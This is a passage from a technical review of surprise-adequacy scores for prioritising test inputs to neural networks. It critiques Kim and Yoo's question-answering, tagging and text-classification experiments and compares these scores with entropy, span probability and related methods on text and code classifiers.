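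Kim and Yoo took their traces from the attention-flow layer because its output reflects both the paragraph and the question. Let $h_t$ be the third layer's vector for word *t* of the paragraph. The attention-flow layer measures how similar $h_t$ is to the vector of each question word, and uses these similarities to compute two averages:

- $\tilde u_t$ is a weighted average of the question's word vectors, with the most weight on the question words most similar to paragraph word *t*.
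- $\tilde h$ is a weighted average of the paragraph's word vectors, with the most weight on words that closely match some word in the question. It is the same for every position in the paragraph.

The output for word *t* joins four vectors end to end:

$$g_t=\big[\,h_t;\ \tilde u_t;\ h_t\circ\tilde u_t;\ h_t\circ\tilde h\,\big]$$

The symbol ∘ means multiplying two vectors element by element. Kim and Yoo call the four parts of $g_t$ sections. Each section has 800 numbers in their set-up, so $g_t$ has 3,200.

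Each word in a paragraph has its own vector, so longer paragraphs produce more vectors, but LSA and MDSA need traces of equal length. Cutting every paragraph to a fixed length could remove the answer, so Kim and Yoo averaged the vectors of all the words in the paragraph. This gave one trace of 3,200 numbers per question. They acknowledge that averaging loses information and call it the simplest way to find out whether the method is feasible.

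An initial two-dimensional plot of the traces showed what information remained after averaging. Questions beginning with "when", "who", "where", "how" and "why" formed separate clusters, so the traces clearly contain information about the type of question. Correct and incorrect answers were much harder to tell apart. Traces for correct answers to "when" questions tended to lie close together, but the training traces overlapped almost all the test traces, whether the answers were right or wrong.

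### A small gap with a tiny p-value

Kim and Yoo computed MDSA and LSA on the whole trace, and LSA on each section separately. Mean whole-trace LSA was −158.4 for correct answers and −152.8 for wrong ones, so wrong answers were more surprising on average, as expected. A rank test gave a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻³³.

The gap is nevertheless small. The standard deviations are 23.9 for correct answers and 23.3 for wrong ones, or about 23.6 combined. If both groups follow normal distributions, the size of the gap and the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one are

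$$\frac{-152.8-(-158.4)}{23.6}\approx 0.24\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.24}{\sqrt 2}\right)\approx 0.57$$

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score. Surprise ranks the wrong answer first 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

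The p-value is tiny because the sample is large. It is the probability of seeing a gap at least this big if surprise had nothing to do with correctness. With 10,570 questions, even a slight tendency is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 questions, the same 57% would give a p-value of about 0.12, which most researchers would not count as evidence. The test depends only on ranks, so the 57% can also be calculated from the published p-value and the number of correct answers, without assuming normal distributions.

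### The hundred most surprising questions

A tester with a small budget cares mostly about the top of the ranking. Kim and Yoo measured exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer, on the 100 questions with the highest scores and compared it with the average for 20 random samples of 100. The last two columns of the table give their results. The second column gives the gap between the mean scores of correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The third gives the chance, calculated from the p-values, that a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one.

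| Score | Gap | Wrong outscores correct | Exact match, top 100 | Exact match, random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSA, whole trace | 0.10 | 53% | 27.0 | 44.6 |
| LSA, whole trace | 0.24 | 57% | 31.0 | 45.35 |
| LSA, section 1 | 0.07 | 52% | 44.0 | 44.35 |
| LSA, section 2 | 0.27 | 58% | 30.0 | 45.95 |
| LSA, section 3 | 0.12 | 54% | 38.0 | 42.2 |
| LSA, section 4 | 0.06 | 51% | 30.0 | 44.95 |

(The paper prints one of the section 3 means without a minus sign, and the gap above assumes that this is a slip.)

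MDSA did best, with 73 wrong answers in its top 100, compared with about 55 in a random 100. A tester labelling at random would need about 133 labels to find 73 wrong answers, so MDSA reduced the labelling by roughly a quarter.

LSA on section 1 found 56 wrong answers, one more than random picking, which contradicts Kim and Yoo's conclusion that all six scores can effectively prioritise questions for labelling. The likely reason is that section 1 is $h_t$, which the network computes before it combines the paragraph with the question. All the questions about a paragraph therefore get the same trace and the same score, even if some are harder than others.

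The result for section 3 is also doubtful. A random set of 100 questions has an expected exact match of 44.97, the model's overall accuracy, but can easily differ from it by 10 points, so the 38.0 for section 3 could be due to chance. The other four scores did clearly better than chance, but their results, from 27.0 to 31.0, are too close to show which is best.

MDSA has one of the lowest results in the top 100, even though it separates correct and wrong answers poorly overall. This is possible because its scores vary more among wrong answers (standard deviation 2,820) than among correct ones (2,137), so the highest scores mostly belong to wrong answers. LSA on section 4 shows a milder version of the same pattern.

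A small shift in the average has a larger effect at the extremes. If the LSA scores for the whole trace followed normal distributions with the published means and standard deviations, the top 100 would contain about 33 correct answers, close to the 31 that Kim and Yoo found. But under the same assumption, labelling the more surprising half of the questions would find only 54% of the wrong answers, compared with 50% for a random half. Surprise could help choose a small first batch to label, but it gives little reason to skip half of the test set, as the Hyundai study proposed for segmentation.

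The type of question could explain some of the advantage. If "why" questions are rare in the training data and hard to answer with exactly the right words, they would have high surprise and low exact match, even if surprise did not distinguish easy "why" questions from hard ones. The strong result for section 2, which is built from the question's words, fits this explanation. Kim and Yoo did not report results within each question type. A tester could also exploit such a pattern by sorting the questions by their first word.

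### A weak model

BiDAF normally answers about two thirds of SQuAD questions correctly. Seo and colleagues report an exact match of 67.7% on the development set, and AllenNLP's *BiDAF*, a later implementation, reaches 66%. Kim and Yoo couldn't obtain trained weights for the original program, so they used a public rewrite, *Implementation of Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension in Keras 2*. The network they tested got only 44.97% right, which is closer to the 40.4% that a simple logistic regression scores on SQuAD's hidden test set than to BiDAF's usual level.

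Overfitting can't be the main explanation, because the network also answered only 51.86% of its training questions correctly. The rewrite or the text preparation may be faulty. For example, according to the documentation, a model trained on lowercase text may work badly on text with capitals.

The weak model matters because surprise-based selection treats similarity to the training data as a sign that the network will succeed. This network fails on 48% of the training questions, so a trace can lie in the middle of the reference set and still be surrounded by traces of questions the network answered wrongly. Kim and Yoo suggest this as a reason why correct and wrong answers overlap so much. One remedy, which they did not try, would be to keep only correctly answered training questions in the reference set.

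Errors are also easy to find in a model that is wrong more than half the time. A good ranking would be far more useful for a model that is usually right. We can't tell from this experiment how well surprise would rank questions for such a model, since a poor model may fail on different questions from a good one. Kim and Yoo later tried better models and reported in *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models* (2021) that question answering "remains challenging" for surprise scores.

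### The probability of the answer span

The experiment lacks an obvious comparison. BiDAF chooses its answer by multiplying the probability of the first word by the probability of the last word and taking the span with the highest product:

$$P(\text{span from } k \text{ to } l)=p^{\text{start}}_k\;p^{\text{end}}_l$$

If the network gives the first word a probability of 0.9 and the last word 0.8, the span gets a probability of 0.72. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the span gets 0.20, so that answer is the better one for a tester to check first. This span probability is an uncertainty score that requires no extra computation, because the network already computes it to give an answer. The program that Kim and Yoo used can also return a confidence score with each answer.

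Kim and Yoo (2021) say that no uncertainty score of the kind they used for other language tasks is available for question answering. But Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, had already used BiDAF's span probabilities to decide whether a sentence contained an answer. They added a "no answer" option to the start and end positions, and the model returned no answer when that option was more probable than the best span.

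In *Controlling Risk of Web Question Answering*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2019) compared several confidence measures for BiDAF and for BERT, a newer pretrained language model. They got the best results from an extra network that uses the model's internal layers and is trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is right.

Most research on such measures concerns selective question answering, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough. The results also apply to test selection, because the answers a system should withhold first are the ones a labeller should check first. The span probability is still a standard baseline for selective question answering, and *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) describes the equivalent score for questions about audio as the simplest confidence function.

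### Unfamiliar questions and wrong answers

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested both the span probability and a measure of unfamiliarity. They trained BERT on SQuAD and tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other collections, including news and trivia. BERT correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, but only 18% to 48% of the questions from the other collections.

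They also trained two small classifiers, a calibrator that predicts whether BERT's answer is right and an outlier detector that predicts whether the question comes from SQuAD. Both use the same seven inputs (the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities) and the same training examples, which include questions from a collection not used in the test. The classifiers differ only in what they predict, so comparing them shows whether detecting unfamiliar questions is a good substitute for predicting errors.

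The table shows what share of the questions BERT could answer while keeping its accuracy at 80% or 90%, starting with the questions each method ranked safest. The last column is the error rate averaged over all possible stopping points, so lower is better. A random order would give about 40.

| Ranking | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% | 24.2 |
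| Span probability | 48.2% | 21.1% | 20.5 |
| Calibrator | 56.1% | 29.4% | 18.5 |
| Span probability averaged over 30 dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% | 18.4 |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% | 9.6 |

The outlier detector was much better than a random order but worse than the plain span probability. Ranking by unfamiliarity selects the many unfamiliar questions that BERT answers correctly and misses the one in five familiar questions that it gets wrong. The outlier detector has no access to activations, so it isn't a surprise score. An activation distance might recognise unfamiliar questions more accurately, but it would still have both problems.

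The same span probability can correspond to lower accuracy on unfamiliar questions. When BERT gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other collections. A tester who ranked a mixed set by span probability alone would therefore trust too many answers to unfamiliar questions. Using a surprise score alongside the span probability might help. Kim and Yoo's experiment couldn't show such a benefit, because all their test questions came from SQuAD.

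### Learning from averaged activations

Kim and Yoo's modest results could mean that averaging removes the information about correctness, or that surprise uses the remaining information poorly. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) provide some evidence for the second explanation in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*. Like Kim and Yoo, they averaged a question-answering model's vectors over all the words of the question and passage, but they used BERT's final layer. They then trained a classifier on a few thousand of these averages, each labeled by whether the model's answer was right.

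On a mixture of SQuAD and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the classifier scored 66.8 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores 50. The span score reached 58.0. On a mixture of SQuAD and Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, the classifier scored 76.3 and the span score reached 71.5. The span score may have been at a disadvantage because Zhang, Gong and Choi added BERT's raw start and end scores instead of multiplying the probabilities. Still, the averaged activations contained useful information about errors.

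The classifier learns from labels which activation features go with errors, while a surprise score uses no labels and counts any unusual feature. When Zhang, Gong and Choi plotted their averages, the two collections were almost completely separate, but right and wrong answers were much harder to tell apart. A distance computed on these averages would mostly reflect which collection a question came from, just as Kim and Yoo's traces mostly reflect the type of question.

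The tested model's own activations may not be necessary. Zhang, Gong and Choi repeated the SQuAD and HotpotQA experiment with vectors from a general-purpose BERT that had never been trained to answer questions. The classifier judged 63.5% of the answers correctly with these vectors, compared with 65.8% using the question-answering model's activations and 58.2% using the span score. Most of the useful information was apparently about the question and passage themselves, and a tester could get it without access to the network's activations.

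Simple features can also help predict whether an answer is right. Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers*, trained small classifiers to make this prediction for answers to SQuAD questions, using a smaller version of BERT. With averaged activations for the question and the answer, the classifier scored 63.6 out of 100. With nine simple features, mainly the length of the answer and its word overlap with the question, it scored 87.2. The comparison somewhat favors the simple features, because each example had 1,536 activation values and there were only 700 examples to learn from.

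Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that the answer's words had more similar activation vectors in the last layers when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Adding this similarity to the simple features raised the score only from 87.2 to 88.4 on SQuAD, but from 61.9 to 76.4 on SubjQA, a collection of questions about opinions in reviews. Kim and Yoo's average over the whole paragraph would largely hide such a pattern, since a three-word answer makes up only 2.5% of a 120-word paragraph.

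## Text classification, entity tagging and stronger question-answering models

In a second paper, from 2021, Kim and Yoo stopped averaging over whole paragraphs and tested surprise scores on better question-answering models. They also added two other language tasks. In text classification, a network gives a whole text one label, such as positive or negative for a film review. In entity tagging, usually called named entity recognition, the network labels each word of a sentence as part of the name of a person, place, organisation or something else, or as not part of a name.

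### Nine models and their traces

The table lists the models and their test results in percent. The entity-tagging results are F1 scores, which combine the share of tagged names that are correct with the share of true names that the tagger finds.

| Task | Data set | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | IMDB, film reviews, 2 classes | L-mixed | 94.55 accuracy |
| Text classification | IMDB | Transformer | 83.76 accuracy |
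| Text classification | AG News, news articles, 4 topics | L-mixed | 94.21 accuracy |
| Text classification | SST-5, phrases from film reviews, 5 grades of sentiment | Transformer | 44.6 accuracy |
| Entity tagging | CoNLL-2003, 22,137 sentences | LSTM-CRF | 86.77 F1 |
| Entity tagging | CoNLL-2003 | S-LSTM | 90.74 F1 |
| Entity tagging | CoNLL-2003 | TENER | 91.43 F1 |
| Question answering | SQuAD 1.1 | BiDAF | 67.31 exact match |
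| Question answering | SQuAD 1.1 | DocQA | 71.59 exact match |
| Question answering | SQuAD 1.1 | QANet | 70.65 exact match |
| Question answering | SQuAD 1.1 | FusionNet | 72.94 exact match |

The paper appears to have swapped two labels in its question-answering results. It gives BiDAF an exact match of 77.18 and an F1 of 67.31, but F1 can't be lower than exact match because it also gives partial credit for answers that share some words with the reference answer. The table above therefore uses the lower figures for exact match. BiDAF's 67.31 is close to the 67.7 that its creators reported.

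A text classifier reduces each text to a single vector before assigning a label, so Kim and Yoo could take one activation trace per text, as with an image classifier. For entity tagging, they took one trace per word, because the network classifies each word separately. For question answering, they joined the vectors of the answer's first and last words.

### Several clusters under one label

Kim and Yoo plotted traces from an image classifier and from the S-LSTM tagger in two dimensions. The image traces formed one cluster per class, but the tagger's traces for a single label fell into several groups. They suggest this may be because words are discrete and their meaning depends on context. For example, the names of footballers in match reports might produce different traces from the names of politicians, although both name people.

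The plots are only suggestive, since they compare one image model with one tagger. They were also made with t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours together and can make a continuous cloud of points look like separate clusters.

If the clusters are real, a familiar input can lie far from the overall mean. Suppose each trace is a single number. For the label "person", nine tenths of the training traces lie around 0 and one tenth lie around 10, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is then 1. The overall variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them:

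$$1+0.9\times 0.1\times 10^2=10$$

The overall standard deviation is therefore about 3.16. Now take two new traces. One is at 10, in the middle of the smaller group, and the other is at 5, in the gap where there is no training data. Their MDSA scores are

$$\frac{|10-1|}{3.16}\approx 2.85\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|5-1|}{3.16}\approx 1.26$$

The familiar trace scores more than twice as high as the unfamiliar one, so a tester would label the wrong input first.

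### MLSA and MMDSA

Kim and Yoo proposed two formulas that account for clusters. They call these formulas multimodal, in the statistical sense of a distribution with several peaks.

Multimodal likelihood-based surprise, MLSA, replaces the kernel density estimate in LSA with a Gaussian mixture. The tester fits *K* Gaussian distributions to the reference set, each with its own weight $w_j$, mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $C_j$. The score is the negative logarithm of their combined density at the new trace *x*:

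$$\mathrm{MLSA}(x)=-\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_j\,N(x\mid\mu_j,C_j)$$

Multimodal Mahalanobis-distance surprise, MMDSA, compares the new trace with one cluster only:

1. Divide the reference set into *k* clusters with k-means, an algorithm that moves *k* centres around until each trace belongs to the nearest one.
2. Repeat this for different values of *k*, and keep the value with the highest average silhouette index.
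3. Compute the mean and covariance of each cluster.
4. For a new trace, find the nearest cluster and compute MDSA from that cluster's mean and covariance.

The silhouette index measures how well a trace fits its cluster. Let *A* be its average distance to the other traces in the same cluster, and *B* its average distance to the traces in the nearest other cluster. The index is

$$S=\frac{B-A}{\max(A,B)}$$

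If *A* is 2 and *B* is 8, the index is 0.75. It approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, and is near 0 for a trace on the border between two clusters.

In the example above, both formulas put the two new traces in the right order. MMDSA gives 0 to the trace at 10 and 5 to the trace in the gap, and MLSA gives 3.2 and 13.4. But they treat small clusters differently. MMDSA gives 0 to a trace at 0, in the middle of the larger group, the same as it gives the trace at 10. MLSA gives the trace at 0 a score of 1.0, lower than the 3.2 for the trace at 10, because the larger group contains nine times as many training traces.

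Ordinary LSA places a hill on every training trace, so in principle it can already handle clusters, but the hills may be too wide. Scott's rule, a common default for the bandwidth, multiplies the spread of the whole reference set by $n^{-1/(d+4)}$, where *n* is the number of traces and *d* is their length. With 10,000 traces, this factor is 0.16 if each trace is a single number, which makes the hills narrow, but 0.92 if each trace has 100 numbers. Each hill is then almost as wide as the whole set, and the gaps between clusters largely disappear. If Kim and Yoo used this rule, it could explain why a mixture sometimes worked better.

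The silhouette index needs at least two clusters, so it can't be used to detect when the traces form only one, and MMDSA may split a single cluster unnecessarily. Each part then has fewer traces for estimating a covariance matrix, and too few traces probably made MDSA unstable on CIFAR-100. Clustering also starts from random positions, so the researchers computed each clustered score five times and used the average.

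### Entity tagging

To test each score, Kim and Yoo plotted the same two accuracy curves that Kim and colleagues had used for image classifiers. For the first, inputs are added starting with the least surprising, and for the second, starting with the most surprising. If the score works, accuracy falls along the first curve and rises along the second.

Several single-cluster scores failed this test on entity tagging. For S-LSTM, LSA did not separate easy words from hard ones among the words outside any name. For TENER's organisation names, MDSA separated easy and hard words only slightly, and LSA ranked them backwards, so the tagger did better on the words with the highest scores. LSA also ranked S-LSTM's miscellaneous names backwards. A tester who labelled words from the top of a backwards ranking would find fewer errors than by choosing words at random.

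MLSA fixed both S-LSTM failures, and the clustered formulas improved the ranking in many other cases. It is hard to tell how many, because the paper plots only five of the fifteen tagger-label combinations. The paper also gives no summary statistics for the curves, such as how early the errors appear on average, so readers have to compare the scores by eye.

Two existing scores, DSA and the variation ratio, also did well. DSA compares a new trace with its nearest neighbour, so it doesn't matter whether that neighbour belongs to a small cluster far from the overall mean. The variation ratio is the share of 100 Monte Carlo dropout runs that changed the predicted label. Both scores need more computing than LSA or MDSA, but their success weakens the case for the clustered formulas in tagging, where a tester can use DSA. However, neither DSA nor LSA tracked accuracy well on S-LSTM's person names.

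The researchers also tried an uncertainty score designed for sequences, the log-probability of the most likely label sequence divided by sentence length. It did poorly on two of the five plots. The researchers suspect this is because the score is the same for every word in a sentence, although usually only a few words are difficult.

### Question answering with better models

On SQuAD, MDSA scores did not separate BiDAF's good answers from its bad ones. For DocQA, questions with high LSA scores could have a higher exact match than questions with low scores, the opposite of what a tester needs. The clustered formulas reduced these problems but did not solve them, with MMDSA helping on BiDAF and MLSA on DocQA. Surprise scores worked especially poorly on BiDAF and the two models derived from it, DocQA and QANet, so they presumably worked better on FusionNet.

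These results cast doubt on the positive findings of 2020, when MDSA was the best of six scores for BiDAF, and BiDAF wrongly answered 73 of the 100 questions that MDSA rated most surprising. Both the model and the trace changed between the experiments, and either change could have removed the effect. The BiDAF network tested in 2020 answered only 44.97% of the test questions correctly, compared with about 67% for the one tested in 2021. The 2020 trace was an average over all the words of the paragraph, while the 2021 trace used the answer's first and last words. To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers would have had to test the old trace on the new model or the new trace on the old one.

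In 2020, Kim and Yoo suggested that correct and wrong answers overlapped partly because the model was weak. If so, a better model should have made the difference clearer, but it didn't. This may be because the averaged trace contained a lot of information about the type of question. If the earlier success came mainly from unusual and difficult types, a trace taken from the answer words might have lost that information.

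The new trace may also mix surprise with answer length. The two halves of the trace are identical only for one-word answers, where the first and last words are the same. These answers could therefore form their own cluster, whether or not they are correct. The researchers could check this by plotting the curves separately for short and long answers.

### Text classification

Surprise worked better on text classification. On AG News and IMDB, all three ordinary formulas (DSA, LSA and MDSA) ranked the texts as Kim and Yoo expected, and so did entropy. The two dropout-based scores (variation ratio and BALD) hardly separated easy texts from hard ones.

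BALD measures disagreement between dropout runs by subtracting the average entropy of the individual runs from the entropy of their average prediction. It is high if half the runs give a review a probability of 1 of being positive and the other half give it a probability of 1 of being negative. It is zero if every run gives both classes a probability of 0.5, even though the label is just as uncertain. BALD can therefore miss errors on ambiguous reviews.

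On SST-5 the order reversed, and both dropout-based scores did better than surprise and entropy. The model was right only 44.6% of the time. Kim and Yoo suggest it was either undertrained or overfitted, which would make its training traces a poor reference set. They gave a similar explanation for BiDAF in 2020. But entropy, which doesn't use a reference set, also did badly on SST-5, so poor traces can't be the whole explanation.

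The replication study *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* also took its film reviews from IMDB, and it tested the clustered formulas and dropout on them as well. The table adds those results to the study's figures for entropy, DSA, MDSA and LSA. All the scores are on the same scale, where a random order scores about 50. The dropout score is the variation ratio over 200 runs.

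| Score | Ordinary reviews | With damaged reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 73.5 | 68.9 |
| DSA | 66.2 | 65.2 |
| MDSA | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| MMDSA | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| Dropout | 60.4 | 56.6 |
| MLSA | 56.0 | 57.6 |
| LSA | 55.8 | 56.1 |

DSA and MDSA beat dropout, as they did in Kim and Yoo's curves, but entropy beat all the surprise formulas. Someone testing an ordinary text classifier therefore has little reason to use surprise alone.

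Clustering doesn't always help. MMDSA did worse than MDSA on IMDB and on all three image tasks, with or without damaged inputs. Over the eight test sets it averaged 61.0, against 65.8 for MDSA. MLSA beat LSA on seven of the eight, but its average of 62.9 was below MDSA's. Weiss and Tonella conclude that clustered formulas can improve on single-cluster ones, which is true of MLSA but not of MMDSA. These were all classification tasks with a separate reference set for each class, so there may have been few real clusters left to find.

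There is reason to expect one cluster per class in a classifier because, after long enough training, the last-layer traces of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, a pattern called neural collapse. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) uses this geometry to rank inputs. On a transformer trained on AG News, its method did better than every other score tested, including LSA and DSA.

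### Combining unfamiliarity with doubt between classes

Li and colleagues tested two BERT-based classifiers, one on AG News and one on DBPedia, a set of short encyclopedia texts in 14 classes. MLSA and MMDSA scored only between 51 and 59 on unaltered texts, but they were again applied through surprise coverage. Li and colleagues' own method, DuFP, is a better guide to what unfamiliarity can add, because it uses a density score directly.

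DuFP computes a weighted sum of two scores. The atypicality score is high when few training traces of the predicted class lie near the new trace, so it works much like LSA. The ambiguity score compares the predicted class with the strongest competing class, and is high when the trace could easily belong to either. After rescaling both scores to the same range, the researchers gave ambiguity a weight of 0.8 and atypicality 0.2 on most of their data sets.

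On unaltered AG News texts, this ordering scored 86.3, slightly above entropy's 85.1. On DBPedia it scored 95.6, against 90.6 for entropy. A better ranking is especially valuable on DBPedia because the classifier is right 99.03% of the time, so a tester picking texts at random would need to label about a hundred to find one error. When Li and colleagues varied the weights, a mixture typically did better than either score alone, and most of the benefit came from ambiguity. Unfamiliarity thus seems more useful alongside a measure of doubt between classes than in place of one.

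They also compared ways of estimating density. DuFP uses the distance to a nearby training trace, which adapts to clusters without needing their number to be set in advance. This worked better in every setting than a kernel density, a single Gaussian or the kind of Gaussian mixture that MLSA uses. But DuFP is slower than entropy. On DBPedia, with 560,000 training texts, it took 19 minutes, while entropy took less than a tenth of a second once the predictions were available.

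Surprise scores have other uses on text. *Quality Assurance of A GPT-based Sentiment Analysis System* (2023) applied them to a fine-tuned GPT model that classifies Amazon reviews, to detect anomalous texts. The model does not necessarily misclassify these texts.

### Classifiers of program code

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) reports the broadest test outside images and ordinary text, covering 17 fine-tuned models that classify program code. Three models detect clones, which are pieces of code that do the same thing. Five detect security vulnerabilities, and nine detect technical debt, meaning shortcuts that will make the code harder to maintain. The models range from small ones such as CodeBERT to CodeLLaMA, with 7 billion parameters. Labels are expensive because checking the models' answers can require an expert.

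The researchers combined each score with 12 sampling methods. The table shows results for one of the best at finding failures, which samples inputs at random but favours those with higher scores. The figures are the median number of failures among 200 labelled inputs. For vulnerabilities, the figure for simple random sampling is estimated from the models' error rates.

| Score | Clones | Technical debt | Vulnerabilities |
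|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 41 | 80 | about 77 |
| Entropy | 92 | 84 | 94 |
| Top probability | 83 | 102 | 92 |
| LSA | 71 | 106 | 78 |
| MDSA | 85 | 108 | 72 |
| DSA | 97 | 119 | 68 |

Surprise did much better here than on film reviews. DSA found the most failures in two of the three tasks, and all three surprise formulas beat both uncertainty scores on technical debt. One likely reason is that most of the technical-debt models can give several labels to the same piece of code, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 1 and entropy doesn't have its usual meaning.

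On vulnerabilities, however, DSA and MDSA found fewer failures than random selection. A tester can't predict from accuracy alone whether surprise will help. The vulnerability models are weak, with accuracies between 46% and 69%, which would fit the pattern seen on SST-5, but surprise worked well on the technical-debt models, which are also weak, at 42% to 75%. A tester would therefore need to try surprise on a small labelled sample first.

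DSA's lead on clones is also uncertain, and entropy was the more dependable choice. The middle half of DSA's results spans 78 failures, compared with 8 for entropy. One of the three clone models is 99% accurate and the other two are only 66% and 75% accurate, so DSA may have found many failures in the weak models and few in the accurate one.

Asgari and colleagues also used surprise to estimate a model's accuracy. A queue sorted by surprise is badly suited to this, so the tester instead divides the pool into groups with similar scores, draws a random sample from every group, and weights each group's failure rate by the group's size. On technical debt, with 200 labels and groups based on DSA, the estimate's typical error was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for groups based on entropy and 3.4 for a simple random sample. The simple random sample would need to be about 2.6 times as large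 to match the DSA result, because its error shrinks only with the square root of its size. The gain was smaller on the other two tasks. Across all tasks and sample sizes, LSA and MDSA gave the most accurate estimates, although neither was the best score for finding failures in any of the three tasks above.

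## How many pixels or words become one score

The surprise studies pooled their traces in different ways, chosen mostly for convenience, and no two designs in the table were compared on the same model.

| Task | Design | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | One trace per image, then one score | How strongly each filter responded overall | Apparently, where in the picture it responded |
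| Segmentation | Score each sampled pixel, then average by class | Each pixel's distance from its own class, up to the last step | Position, and how the scores vary within a class |
| Question answering, 2020 | Average all the word vectors, then score | The general character of the paragraph and question | Word order, and which word was unusual |
| Question answering, 2021 | Join the vectors of the answer's first and last words, then score | Both ends of the answer in full | The middle of a long answer, and the rest of the paragraph except for its influence on those two words |
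| Entity tagging | Score each word separately | Which word is surprising | Nothing, but there is no score for the sentence |

Kim and Yoo chose the 2021 designs because averaging loses the differences between words. Even with separate word scores, the tester still needs a sentence score if the annotator has to read whole sentences. The best one depends on the goal. The highest word score makes sense for finding sentences with at least one wrong tag, while the sum may work better for finding as many wrong tags as possible per sentence read.

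### One odd word among a hundred

Suppose a text has 100 words and the trace of each word is a single number. For ordinary words, these numbers vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In this text, one word's trace is shifted by 10 standard deviations.

If the tester averages first, the shift moves the mean by 10/100 = 0.1. The mean of 100 independent words has a standard deviation of 1/√100, which is also 0.1, so the odd word moves the mean by only one standard deviation. About a third of ordinary texts have means at least that far from the expected value.

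If the tester scores each word first, and the 99 ordinary words score 1 each, the average and the maximum are

$$\frac{99\times 1+10}{100}=1.09\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(1,\dots,1,10)=10$$

The maximum makes the odd word obvious. The average of 1.09 is only slightly better than averaging first, because real ordinary words don't all score exactly 1. If they follow a normal distribution, the average score of 100 words has a standard deviation of about 0.06 across texts, so the odd word raises it by 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.09.

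Squaring the scores before averaging helps much more. The odd word then counts as 100, so the average rises from 1 to about 2, which is seven times its normal standard deviation of 0.14. The advantage shrinks when each trace has many values and only one is unusual, because the others add noise. With 100 independent values per word, the same shift raises the average squared distance by only 0.7 standard deviations.

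Averaging first is better at detecting a small shift that affects every word. If all 100 words move by 0.3 in the same direction, the mean moves by three of its standard deviations, and a change that large happens by chance in only about 0.3% of texts. The average squared score rises only from 1 to 1.09, which is within its normal variation, and the maximum hardly changes. An unfamiliar subject or style might cause a shift like this. That could be why the averaged traces in the 2020 experiment separated types of question much better than they separated right answers from wrong ones. The type of question may affect the vectors of many words, while an error may depend on only a few.

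### The distance of an average

For Mahalanobis distance, averaging first can never give a higher value than scoring first, as long as both use the same mean $\mu$ and covariance *S*. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the traces of the words and $\bar x$ their average. Define $z_i=S^{-1/2}(x_i-\mu)$, the deviation of word *i* after rescaling by the usual spread. The MDSA of a word is the length of $z_i$, so

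$$\mathrm{MDSA}(\bar x)=\Big\lVert \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\Big\rVert\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i\rVert=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{MDSA}(x_i)$$

The inequality in the middle is the triangle inequality, by which a walk of several steps can't end further from its start than the total length of the steps. A function whose value at an average never exceeds the average of its values, as here, is called convex. The two sides are equal only when all the deviations point in the same direction. Opposite deviations cancel, so two words at +3 and −3 score 3 each, but their average scores 0.

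The inequality doesn't prove that scoring first ranks inputs better. If averaging first lowered every score by the same proportion, the order would stay the same. It also doesn't apply directly to the numbers from the 2020 experiment, because Kim and Yoo computed the mean and covariance from averaged training traces. Averages vary less than single words, so the same deviation counts as a larger distance.

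LSA isn't convex in general. If half of a text's words have traces in one cluster of training traces and half in another, each word gets a low score, but the average of their traces falls between the clusters and gets a high score.

### Why short texts can look surprising

An average over few words varies more than an average over many. In the example above, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.1 for a 100-word text and 0.2 for a 25-word text. If the reference set consists of 100-word texts, an ordinary 25-word text will typically score twice as high as an ordinary 100-word text. With a cut-off of 3, the tester would flag about 0.3% of the ordinary 100-word texts and 13% of the ordinary 25-word ones. Short texts would fill the top of the queue, whether or not they are difficult for the model.

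If words were independent, the tester could correct for text length by multiplying the distance by $\sqrt{n/100}$, where *n* is the number of words. This would halve the score of a 25-word text. In practice, neighbouring words have related vectors, so the formula would probably overcorrect. A safer method is to compare each text with training texts of similar length. Kim and Yoo did not correct for length.

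The maximum has the opposite bias, because a long text has more chances to contain an extreme value. If the words are independent and normally distributed, the highest score in an ordinary text is typically about 1.8 for 10 words, 2.7 for 100 and 3.4 for 1,000. A tester who uses the maximum therefore needs a length correction too.

### How a pedestrian disappears

Object size has a similar effect in images. *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) reports that pedestrians occupy 0.36% of the pixels in a set of street scenes from a video game. In an image the size of Hyundai's, that would be 619 pixels, enough for one pedestrian about 18 pixels wide and 34 high.

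Suppose all of those pixels score 10 and the rest of the image scores 1. The table shows the image's score under five pooling rules, both in this case and when there is no pedestrian but a single faulty pixel scores 10.

| Pooling rule | Surprising pedestrian | One faulty pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all pixels | 1.03 | 1.00 |
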